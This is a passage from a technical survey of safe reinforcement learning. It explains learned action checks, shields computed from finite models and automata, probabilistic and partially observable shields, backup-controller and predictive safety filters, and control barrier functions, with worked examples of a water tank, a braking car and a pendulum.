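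For each task and controller, Wang and colleagues recorded 5,000 runs of 300 steps. They added noise to the controller's actions so that enough runs would fail, and labelled every state and action in a run with that run's final score. These labels are crude, since a good action early in a failed run gets a bad score.

MORTAR executes a proposed action a if its predicted score reaches a threshold ψ_min, which was zero in the tests. Otherwise, it looks for a patch p that solves

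minimise (M(s, a + p) − ψ_max)²

subject to ψ_min ≤ M(s, a + p) ≤ ψ_max and A_min ≤ a + p ≤ A_max.

The target ψ_max is two standard deviations above the mean score in the training data, which keeps the search from reaching extreme scores by worsening task performance. The limits A_min and A_max keep the repaired action within the range seen in the data.

To save time, MORTAR takes at most three gradient steps and stops early if the score enters the target range. It then multiplies the patch by a step size α, to avoid sudden movements, and clips the result to the permitted range. The published algorithm does not score the action again after these changes. Suppose a proposal scores −0.3, the full patch would raise the score to 0.1, and the score changes linearly with the size of the patch. If α is 0.5, MORTAR executes an action with a score of −0.1, which its predictor would reject.

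The search method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong answer. MORTAR uses it to find better actions, but the search uses only the predicted score, so it may find an action that the network wrongly rates as safer.

Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR on five simulated tasks for a robot arm: reaching a point, stacking cubes, inserting a peg, balancing a ball and catching one. For each task, they trained one controller with PPO and one with TRPO, two common algorithms. The specifications required the robot to complete the task, so the success rates below do not measure harm. Some tests used a stricter tolerance, such as 12 mm instead of 24 mm for cube stacking. The table includes every setting in which the original controller succeeded less than 95 per cent of the time, averaged over three seeds.

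| Task and controller | Original (%) | Linear layer (%) | MORTAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, PPO | 82 | 74 | 86 |
| Peg insertion, TRPO | 92 | 94 | 98 |
| Strict point reaching, PPO | 66 | 60 | 69 |
| Strict point reaching, TRPO | 71 | 21 | 73 |
| Strict cube stacking, PPO | 86 | 83 | 92 |
| Strict cube stacking, TRPO | 80 | 86 | 83 |
| Strict ball balancing, PPO | 21 | 20 | 29 |

MORTAR improved success by 2 to 8 percentage points in these settings and added about 1.3 milliseconds per step. This is useful but far from a guarantee, since one controller still failed at ball balancing 71 per cent of the time with MORTAR. MORTAR may also have made one good controller worse. For TRPO on standard ball balancing, one results table shows the success rate falling from 100 to 93 per cent, although another gives 100 per cent for the same test.

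The linear layer often made performance worse, reducing success at catching the ball from 100 to 70 per cent with PPO and from 97 to 60 per cent with TRPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear model cannot represent such complex movements. The comparison is a little unfair, because Dalal and colleagues designed the layer to keep a quantity below a limit at the next step, whereas catching a ball means reaching a goal eventually.

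MORTAR's predictor misclassified 6 to 17 per cent of test examples, and Wang and colleagues identify the acceptance of unsafe actions as a problem for future work. The predictor also applies only to the task and policy that produced its training data, so it suits a finished controller better than an agent that is still learning, whose policy keeps changing.

### Approximate projection with an autoencoder

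Even when a formula for the set of feasible actions exists, exact projection can be slow if the set is not convex. Chzhen and Donti (2026), in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, train an autoencoder as a fast substitute. Its encoder network turns an action into a code, and its decoder network turns the code back into an action. Training pushes the codes of feasible actions into a ball of radius 0.5 and the codes of infeasible ones outside it. A third network learns to recognise feasible actions, and its outputs help train the decoder to produce them from any code in the ball.

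To repair an action, the method encodes it, moves the code to the nearest point in the ball, and decodes the result. For example, a code of length 0.8 shrinks to length 0.5. The projection of the code is exact, but the decoded action is not guaranteed to be feasible.

Chzhen and Donti tested the method on four two-dimensional non-convex shapes, with three kinds of objective for each. With one decoder, at least 99.9 per cent of outputs were feasible in eight of the twelve combinations. The worst results came from "Two Moons", which consists of two separate crescents, where between 83.5 and 96.8 per cent of outputs were feasible. The method took less than 0.7 milliseconds per answer on average. FSNet, which runs an iterative correction, took between 1.8 and 5.4 milliseconds, and at least 98.3 per cent of its outputs were feasible.

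Using two decoders raised feasibility on Two Moons to 100 per cent for all three objectives, but reduced it on another shape from 100 per cent to between 56 and 86 per cent.

The perfect result on Two Moons means either that the decoder learned to use only one crescent or that the test happened to miss the codes that lead to the gap between the two. The decoder is a continuous function, so it maps a ball to a single connected region. If some codes decode to one crescent and some to the other, codes in between must decode to the gap. The average distance from the best objective value grew for all three objectives, which fits the decoder using only one crescent. In a separate test, Chzhen and Donti trained the autoencoder on only 10 per cent of each shape and again got 100 per cent feasibility. They suggest this was probably because the smaller region was simpler to learn. A repair step can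 thus raise its feasibility rate by leaving out much of the allowed set.

In reinforcement learning, the method reduced violations without eliminating them. On a Safety Gymnasium task in which a simulated robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, average violations per 1,000-step episode fell from 167 with ordinary PPO to 24 with the autoencoder. Average reward fell from 13.3 to −1.1, so the robot had largely stopped reaching goals. A version of PPO that penalises violations averaged 54 violations and a reward of 2.2.

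Chzhen and Donti do not claim a hard guarantee, and say their method is not meant to replace strict projection where exact feasibility is essential. They also note that training depends on representative examples of both feasible and infeasible actions. In the robot task, "feasible" meant only that an action caused no immediate violation, so even a perfect decoder would not have ruled out actions that lead to violations later.

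### When a learned check can carry a guarantee

A learned check can support a high-probability safety guarantee if the designer can bound its errors and knows a safe place to start. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) proves this for a setting where each transition has a safety cost that must not exceed a known limit, and the agent knows neither these costs nor the transition probabilities. For any chosen p, the algorithm satisfies the constraint at every step of every episode with probability at least 1 − p.

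The proof assumes that the cost is a linear function of known features:

c(s, a, s′) = γ·φ(s, a, s′).

The designer supplies the feature vector φ, and the algorithm learns the weights γ from noisy measurements. At every check, the algorithm adds to the estimated cost a bonus that is large for transitions unlike those it has already tried. With high probability, this sum is at least the true cost, so the check errs on the side of rejection.

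In the data centre example, suppose we know from the data only that load raises the temperature by 1.8 to 2.2 degrees per unit and cooling lowers it by 0.8 to 1.2. A cautious layer has to assume the worst case, 2.2 and 0.8. It then repairs the original proposal to a load of about 0.74 and cooling of 0.78, compared with 0.9 and 0.8 when it uses the average estimates. More data would narrow the ranges and allow a higher load.

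To cover all steps at once, Shi and colleagues multiply the measure of unfamiliarity by a factor of at least

σ√(d log((2 + 2TD²/λ)/p)) + √λ L.

Here σ describes the measurement noise, d is the number of features, T is the total number of steps, D and L bound the sizes of the features and weights, and λ is a tuning constant. Reducing the failure probability p increases the first term only slightly. If 2 + 2TD²/λ is one million, reducing p from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent increases that term by about 12 per cent. But p does not include the chance that the linear assumption is wrong. The bonus accounts for noise and limited data, and more data will not correct a model with the wrong form.

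A reliable estimate of the next cost can check only one step ahead, so Shi and colleagues work backwards from the end of the episode. They first find the final states that pass the check. At the step before, they allow an action only if every possible transition passes the check and every possible next state belongs to the safe set already found. They repeat this until they reach the start. The induction argument for all-time safety then uses a learned cost estimate instead of a known one. As before, the guarantee covers only the episode.

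This requires two more pieces of knowledge. The algorithm needs a list of the states that each action could lead to, though not their probabilities. If the list omits an unsafe state, the agent may enter it. The algorithm also needs a known safe plan with known costs, because without one it could not rule out a violation in the first episode. The agent explores only within this plan at first and expands outwards as its estimates improve.

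The linear safety layer has no proven error bound and no safe plan for later steps. The theorem does not apply to it because its neural network learns its own features, even though both methods are called "linear".

Learning efficiently as well as safely requires further assumptions. One is star convexity, which roughly means that a straight line from the features of a known safe action to those of any other action stays inside the set of available features. The agent can then move gradually from the known safe action towards a better one. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that autonomous driving cannot satisfy this assumption, because avoiding collisions splits the possible actions into separate groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The paper proposes a weaker condition that restricts the set only near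 the known safe action and near the constraint boundary.

The known plan also affects how much reward the agent must give up while it learns. Shi and colleagues prove that any safe algorithm, given enough episodes, loses reward at least proportional to 1/Δ². Here Δ is the gap between the limit and the highest cost in the known plan, minus an allowance for differences between possible next states. Halving Δ quadruples this minimum loss, so a known plan that runs close to the limit is a poor starting point for learning.

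## Shields computed from a finite model

The backward search of Shi and colleagues stops at the end of an episode and relies on learned costs. If a designer can list everything a system might do in a finite model, a computer can produce a shield by running a similar search without a fixed end point or estimated costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to learning agents, including one that opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot water tank to save energy.

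The tank holds 100 litres. In each one-second step, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three steps.

### From rules to an automaton

Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule for closing the valve is

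G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A second formula swaps "open" and "closed", and two more require the water level to stay within its limits.

Shields enforce safety specifications, which are specifications whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps, such as "the tank never overflows." "The tank is full at some point" is not a safety specification, because however long the tank has stayed half empty, it might still fill later.

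A program then translates the formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the history one step at a time and enters an error state when a rule is broken. Its other states record only what can affect whether a rule is broken later. For the valve, this is the current setting and whether the valve has kept it for one, two, or at least three steps, which makes six states besides the error state. Closing the valve after it has been open for only two steps leads to the error state.

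### Solving the tank as a game

The designer also supplies a model of how the tank's level can change. The level, in whole litres, rises by 0, 1 or 2 when the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 when it is closed. The designer doesn't have to specify how likely each change is.

Pairing each state of the automaton with each state of the model gives the positions of a game. The system chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses how the level changes. The system loses if a rule is ever broken. For the tank, the game has 602 positions.

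To solve it, the computer starts with the set W₀ of all positions that break no rule now, and repeatedly deletes those that the system cannot defend:

Wᵢ₊₁ = the positions in Wᵢ from which some action leads back into Wᵢ, whatever the environment does.

The process must stop because there are finitely many positions to delete. The positions that remain form the winning region, which is an invariant safe set, like the set of safe distances and speeds for the braking car. But a computer finds this set by elimination instead of an engineer deriving it from physics.

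Suppose the level may reach but not exceed 100 litres. The first round deletes positions with 99 or 100 litres in which the valve has to stay open for at least one more step, since the level could rise by 2 litres. The second round deletes positions with 97 or 98 litres and two more steps to go. Opening a closed valve at 95 litres could lead to a deleted position, 97 litres with two steps to go, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 94 litres.

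A one-step check would allow opening the valve at 97 litres, because the level would be at most 99 after one step. But the valve would then have to stay open for two more steps, and the level could reach 103. Alshiekh and colleagues give a threshold of 93 instead of 94 because their formula requires the level to stay strictly below 100. At the low end, their shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three steps with the valve closed can drain 3 litres.

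The winning region can also be empty. In a 6-litre tank, the system would have to open the valve at 1 litre to avoid running dry, and three open steps could then raise the level to 7 litres. No controller can satisfy the rules for this tank, and the computation shows this before the agent acts.

### A list before the choice or a correction after it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, which is a form of masking. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it would lead outside the winning region. Both use the same winning region, so they allow the same actions. The post-posed shield works with a finished policy that was not designed for a shield, whereas the preemptive shield needs an agent that can choose from a changing list.

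The basic post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, which may be useless. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions instead. Suppose a robot ranks north first, east second and south third, but there is a wall to the north and another robot could move in from the east. The shield picks south, the first safe action in the ranking. It chooses an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

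### What the proof guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every history the agent, shield and environment can produce satisfies the specification, and that the shield can always offer at least one action. This is the strongest of the guarantees, and it holds during and after training. The deletion procedure makes the check sound over all later steps and ensures that a safe action exists. The initial state is safe if it lies in the winning region. The remaining risks are mismatches between the real system and the model, sensors or formulas.

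The model must include every transition that can occur. If the inlet sometimes delivers 2.5 litres, opening at 94 litres can bring the level to 101.5. Alshiekh and colleagues count any position where the environment departs from the model as a win for the system, so the proof does not apply from that point on.

The shield must also observe the state correctly. If the gauge reads 94 litres when the tank holds 95, the level can reach 101. The designer can allow for a known gauge error of 1 litre by lowering the threshold by 1 litre.

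Finally, the specification has to match what its author intended. The tank's formulas do not mention temperature, so the shield would let the agent deliver water that is cold or hot enough to scald someone.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the history so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. But a crude model still causes unnecessary blocking. If the real inlet never delivers more than 1.5 litres per step, opening at 95 litres would be safe, but a shield computed for inflows of up to 2 litres would block it.

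### Four simulated tests

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a car, a video game and the tank. In one grid, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In another, it also had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the agents without a shield received negative rewards for breaking the rules. In the grid with the opponent, only the agent whose shield accepted three ranked proposals and did not penalize unsafe ones found the best path.

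The car drove around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. The only input to its shield was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. That was enough to prevent every crash, while the agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The coarse model worked partly because the car could turn tightly. In each step it moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees, so it needed only about 23 pixels to turn away from a wall straight ahead.

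In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent controlled a submarine. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The agent never broke these two rules, but its score did not improve. The rules did not cover the enemies and other objects that the submarine has to avoid or destroy, so the submarine could still be lost without breaking either rule.

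For the tank, the computation took less than a second, and agents with a shield reached the best policy sooner than those without.

These results show that the method works and that small shields take little computation. Every test ran in a simulator, so the results provide little evidence about how well a model would cover a real system. For the two grids, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the shield an exact model.

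### When some risk is unavoidable

This kind of shield ignores probabilities and blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In a system where every action carries some risk, it has nothing safe to offer. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, propose a δ-shield for such systems. For each action a, it calculates v(a), the lowest achievable probability of a later violation if the agent takes a now and chooses as safely as possible afterwards. It allows a if

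δ · v(a) ≤ v(a*),

where a* is the safest action available. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0, it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the minimum risk.

The weakness is the assumption that the agent will be careful after each action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with two choices followed by an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. At each choice, the agent can proceed safely or take an action that adds another 10 per cent risk. Taking the risky action once gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows this because it is less than twice the minimum of 10 per cent. The same comparison applies at the second choice, so the shield allows the risky action again, and the total risk rises to 27.1 per cent. With ten such choices, it would be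 69 per cent. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely.

A better formula cannot remove the whole problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with a safe agent. Suppose a courier has an equal chance of being sent down the left or the right road, each road has a fatal shortcut, and the permitted risk is 50 per cent. A courier who would take only one of the shortcuts is within the limit, but one who would take both is certain to die. When a courier on the left road proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about what that courier would have done on the right. If it allows both shortcuts, it is unsafe, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a safe courier who would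 take only that one. With a permitted risk of zero, the conflict disappears because the shield can judge each path separately.

Heck and colleagues' online shield restricts the agent's choices to keep it within the safety limit. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the proposed actions it blocked and adds one to its permitted list only if the worst policy that the longer list would allow stays within the limit. Updating the list during an episode would be unsafe because the shield could approve the left shortcut when a courier is on the left and the right shortcut when a courier is on the right.

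In a power-management task with a risk limit of 1 per cent, a reward-seeking agent reached a bad state with a probability of 48 per cent, both with no shield and with a variant of the δ-shield that limits the absolute increase in risk. The online shield kept the risk at about 1 per cent and allowed 79 per cent of actions, compared with 77 per cent for the zero-risk shield. The difference in allowed actions was larger in a drone-delivery task with a risk limit of 20 per cent, where the online shield allowed 54 per cent at a risk of 16 per cent and the zero-risk shield allowed 21 per cent.

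Unlike the guarantee for the tank, this one requires the designer to know how likely each transition is as well as which transitions are possible. Heck and colleagues assume that these probabilities are exactly right.

### When the state is partly hidden

If the shield cannot observe the state, it can keep a list of all the states the system might be in. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, call this list the belief support. The shield updates the list after each action and observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still meet the specification from every belief support that could follow.

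Missing information can make safety impossible even if the model is perfect. Suppose the tank's gauge fails when the level is known. With the valve closed, the level falls by 0 or 1 litre per step, so the range of possible levels widens by 1 litre each step, or by 2 if the valve is open. Within 100 steps, the range exceeds the tank's capacity, and no valve setting is safe for every level in it. Occasional gauge readings would narrow the range again. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving, and at one point it did so when the shield had blocked two directions.

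The shield still needs no probabilities. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model may again include transitions that cannot happen in reality. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model needs exactly the right set of transitions, because a path to the goal might otherwise exist only in the model. Even then, the shield guarantees only that an agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, with no limit on how long this takes. In the task with the scan, an agent choosing randomly among the allowed actions reached the goal in only 8 per cent of episodes.

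Carr and colleagues tested six grid tasks with up to several thousand states, training each agent for 5,000 episodes. An average of 3,153 episodes ended in a violation without a shield, and none did with one. Agents that received the belief support as extra information but had no shield still made unsafe choices, since the belief support shows which states the agent might be in but not which actions would lead to danger later.

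### Choosing a better substitute for Dyna-Q

Replacing an unsafe action with a safe one can still leave an agent stuck. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this problem for Dyna-Q, an algorithm that stores a value for each action in each state and improves these values using simulated experience from a model of its environment.

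Their shield first checks whether the agent's current policy is safe for the next N steps. If it is, the agent continues. Otherwise, the shield copies the values for nearby states and updates the copy by simulating moves, replacing any unsafe move as it would in reality. The agent then chooses an action from the updated values, and the shield checks that action once more before executing it. The safety proof depends only on this last check. It assumes that the designer has supplied a controller that is safe in the new environment, so the prediction improves only the choice among safe actions.

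Jin and colleagues trained an agent on small grids and then changed the grids in two tests. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned route, and in the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. Without a shield, the agent collided in both tests. The table gives the average path length, where 1 is the shortest possible, and the computing time per step.

| Method | Path with new obstacles | Path with gate | Seconds per step with new obstacles | Seconds per step with gate |
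|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if unsafe | never arrived | 1.000 | – | 0.747 |
| Predictive, N = 0 | never arrived | 1.073 | – | 0.862 |
| Predictive, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.150 | 0.936 |
| Predictive, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.764 | 0.965 |
| Retrained, no shield | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.718 | 0.729 |

Looking one step ahead was enough to get around the obstacles. Stopping worked best at the gate because the gate opened soon. If it had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been faster.

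The approach is less useful when obstacles move. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of the largest grid tested. A sound shield has to treat all those cells as dangerous, which leaves the agent little room to plan.

### How the computation grows

Solving the game is fast relative to its size. Each round deletes at least one position or ends the search, so a game with n positions needs at most n rounds. But n grows quickly with the system. Ten tanks like the one above have about 6 × 10²⁷ joint positions. If the tanks don't affect each other, ten separate shields with 602 positions each are enough, but a shared water supply would rule that out. Measuring a continuous quantity more finely also adds positions, and with several quantities these increases multiply.

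The size of the automaton depends on what the formula requires it to store. A rule that the valve must keep each setting for 20 steps needs 40 states. A rule that an alarm must always repeat what a sensor showed 20 steps earlier needs at least 2²⁰ states, about a million, because the automaton has to store the last 20 readings. Both formulas are easy to write, so a formula's length is a poor guide to the automaton's size. The game combines the automaton with the model, so it can be as large as the product of their sizes.

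Hidden states make the growth much worse. A system with 270 states, like one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, has more than 10⁸¹ possible belief supports. In the worst case, finding a safe policy takes time exponential in the size of the model. Carr and colleagues still computed each of their shields within a few minutes. They used a method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) that searches for a large winning region instead of the largest one. The resulting shield is still sound but may block actions unnecessarily.

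Other shortcuts weaken the guarantee. For Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues left the dots out of the safety model because they affect only the score. This reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², still too many to analyse at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead and computed the risk from each ghost separately. The largest shield took about six hours to compute on one processor core. In a small maze with one ghost, the share of games won during training rose from 4 to 84 per cent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it stayed at zero, which Jansen and colleagues attribute to ghosts encircling Pac-Man beyond the ten-step horizon.

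Treating the ghosts separately could also underestimate the danger. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, he could escape either one alone by running away from it. Each calculation can therefore give a risk of zero, even though he is certain to be caught.

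## Backup controllers and safety filters for moving machines

The positions and speeds of a car or a robot arm vary continuously, so a shield's list of states soon becomes too long to search. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, adds that a robot may face obstacle layouts nobody has seen before. The layout then has to be part of the state, which makes the list longer still. Before each move, his method instead checks only the path the machine is about to take.

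### Checking the way out first

The designer supplies a backup controller and an invariant safe set in which that controller can keep the machine indefinitely. For the braking car, the backup controller is full braking, and the set contains the states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall.

The check simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup controller from the resulting state. It accepts the action only if every state on this path is safe and the path ends in the invariant safe set. If the action fails the check, the backup controller acts instead. This is safe because the machine is still on a path that passed the same check one step earlier.

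Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s, its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², and the repair step runs once a second. The agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The table shows the car's distance to the wall and its speed after each second if it accelerates as proposed and if it coasts.

| Seconds | Accelerate, then brake fully | Coast, then brake fully |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 m, 22 m/s | 40 m, 20 m/s |
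| 2 | 19.5 m, 17 m/s | 22.5 m, 15 m/s |
| 3 | 5 m, 12 m/s | 10 m, 10 m/s |
| 4 | through the wall | 2.5 m, 5 m/s |
| 5 | – | 0 m, stopped |

The check rejects the acceleration. Coasting just passes and any positive acceleration fails, so projection changes the proposal from 2 to 0 m/s². Replacement with the backup action changes it to −5 m/s². *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that a replacement can lie so far from the proposal that the agent cannot complete its task, and projection tries to avoid this. But after one second of coasting, this car has no distance to spare and must brake fully for the next four seconds. With replacement, it would instead be 42.5 m away at 15 m/s after one second, with 20 m to spare.

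### Simplex and model predictive shielding

Engineers call this arrangement of an untrusted main controller, a trusted backup and a switch between them the Simplex architecture. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write the switch as

executed action = the proposed action, if the predicted state lies in S_h; the backup action, otherwise.

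S_h is the invariant safe set. An explicit version uses a formula to check whether a state is in S_h, such as d ≥ v²/(2b) for the car. An implicit version checks by simulating the backup controller. Hamilton and colleagues note that explicit versions tend to need less computation, but implicit ones can be easier to build because it is hard to write down S_h without making it too small.

From each state in S_h, some action must lead to a next state that violates no constraint and is also in S_h. Hamilton and colleagues require only the first condition. Taken literally, their definition includes the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, because full braking would leave it 12.5 m from the wall a second later. The car would still be moving too fast to stop before hitting the wall.

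Their implicit version requires the backup controller to keep the machine safe until a time T. That is enough for the finite tasks they study, but if T is shorter than the time the machine needs to stop, the check does not cover what happens after T. Similarly, *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that a method called Black-box Simplex guarantees safety for unlimited time only if all the safe states form a recoverable set for the backup controller.

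Bastani's model predictive shielding builds this requirement into the check. He calls a state recoverable if the backup controller, starting there, reaches the invariant safe set within N steps and passes only through safe states on the way. The shield executes the learned policy's action if it leads to a recoverable state and the backup action otherwise. By the same induction as before, a machine that starts in a recoverable state always stays in recoverable states. If the simulation takes too long, the shield can stop it and reject the learned policy's action without losing the guarantee.

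Bastani divides the backup controller into two policies. An equilibrium policy keeps a resting machine at rest, and a recovery policy is meant to bring a moving machine to rest. Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the shield simulates it before using it. A poor recovery policy makes fewer states recoverable, so the shield intervenes more often.

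Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole, with the pole's angle limited to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). He trained the policies on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, the learned policy was perfectly safe without a shield and earned more reward than with one. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded policy remained perfectly safe. When he removed the recovery policy, the cart was still safe but hardly moved, because the shield kept it inside the invariant set.

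These results fit the theorem, which covers any learned policy, including one that runs for longer than it was trained to. The theorem assumes that the shield uses an exact model of the dynamics, that nothing random happens, and that the obstacles' locations are known.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) describes a related check for a drone, which uses the drone's current state as the refuge. The check accepts an action only if every state it could lead to is free of obstacles and lies in the current state's backward reachable set, which is the set of states from which the drone could return to its current state. The check would be worthless if the current state were unsafe. The paper argues that the current state is safe because the check has been running since launch and would never have let the drone reach an unsafe state. This argument holds if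 the launch state was safe and the check has been sound ever since.

### Keeping the previous plan

Model predictive shielding tests a single way out, so it rejects any action after which that one fails, even if another would work. A car that cannot stop before an obstacle may still be able to steer around it. The predictive safety filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, propose searches for a way out at every step. It looks for a sequence of N actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that solves

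minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖

subject to three conditions. The predicted states must follow the model, every state and action must stay within its limits, and the last state must lie in a terminal set. From any state in the terminal set, a known terminal controller can satisfy the constraints from then on. The machine executes only u₀, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, it projects the proposal onto the first actions of safe plans.

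The filter also needs a fallback for when it finds no new plan. Suppose it has just found a plan of 20 actions and the machine has executed the first. If the model is exact, the machine is now where the plan predicted, so the other 19 actions still lead safely to the terminal set. The filter can therefore shorten its horizon to 19 steps, for which a solution is guaranteed to exist. If it keeps failing to find a 20-step plan, it shortens the horizon to 18, then 17, and so on. When no steps remain, the machine is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. If the filter finds a 20-step plan before then, it returns to normal operation.

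There may be no new plan because the terminal set does not have to be invariant. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging to upright without going beyond −60 or 185 degrees. Their terminal set contained states within 30 degrees of hanging at up to 30 degrees per second, and their terminal controller applied no force. A pendulum that is still swinging outwards at 30 degrees therefore leaves the set. It remains safe, since a frictionless pendulum a metre long would turn back at about 32 degrees, well within the limits. But an old plan that ends at such a state cannot always be extended by another step inside the set.

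The solver can also miss a plan that exists, because the problem is usually not convex for a nonlinear machine. With an exact model, the machine can replay the rest of the old plan without solving anything. The published algorithm solves the shorter problem instead, so in practice its guarantee requires the solver to succeed, though the old plan gives it a feasible starting point.

The pendulum's learning algorithm began with a little data from near the hanging position. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of movement, the pendulum reached the upright position without violating a constraint. Without the filter, the same learning policy violated the constraints.

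### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the simulated path with a single inequality. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive inside an invariant safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. For the car, the spare distance h = d − v²/(2b) works. The filter then permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The closer the machine gets, the more slowly h may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

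The car's distance falls at rate v, and its speed changes at the rate of the chosen acceleration a. This gives dh/dt = −v − va/b, and the inequality becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 20 m. If α is 1 per second, the limit is 5 × (20/20 − 1) = 0, so the car may coast but not accelerate, as with projection. If α is 0.5, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. When h reaches zero, only full braking is allowed, whatever α is.

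To repair a proposal, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt(s, u) ≥ −α·h(s) and the machine's limits on u.

For many machines, the rate of change of the state is linear in the action u. The inequality is then also linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Hamilton and colleagues call this an active set-invariance filter. It resembles the linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, but h, unlike a limit on distance alone, already accounts for what happens after the next step.

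The inequality has to hold at every moment, including between updates. With α at 2 per second, the car at 60 m may accelerate at up to 5 m/s². A fast controller would tighten this limit almost immediately as the car sped up. But if the controller updates only once a second, a car accelerating at the limit will be 37.5 m away by the next update, moving at 25 m/s and needing 62.5 m to stop. A safer condition for a slow controller is h(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(s), where s′ is the state at the next update and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this only requires the next state to have some action that keeps the car safe, which is the check in the table above.

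The hard part is finding a valid h. Distance alone does not work, because if h = d, then dh/dt = −v, which does not depend on the pedals. When α is 1, no action satisfies the inequality for a car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s. A formula that assumes brakes of 8 m/s² also fails, because at its boundary the quadratic program requires braking at 8 m/s² and this car can brake at only 5 m/s².

The function h is valid only if every state where h is at least zero has an available action that satisfies the inequality. Finding a valid h therefore means finding an invariant safe set. Simple physics gives one for the car, but not for a walking robot among obstacles. Two valid functions can also conflict. One may require braking at 5 m/s² because of a wall ahead, while another limits braking to 3 m/s² because of a lorry behind.

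Reachability-based filters, which Oh and colleagues list alongside predictive and barrier-function filters, compute the largest safe set by solving an equation over the whole state space. The resulting filter is the least restrictive possible, but this approach brings back the problem of too many states. For larger systems, researchers approximate the solution with neural networks, so the filter itself is learned.

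### A heuristic search with a sound check

None of these guarantees requires the filter to find the best substitute. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard* (Shao et al., 2021), for example, an agent proposes a short plan for a robot, and every plan includes a braking manoeuvre. The safeguard checks whether the region the robot could pass through touches an obstacle. If it does, the safeguard samples other plans, checks them in order of closeness to the proposal, and executes the first that passes. If none passes, the robot carries on with the braking manoeuvre from its previous plan.

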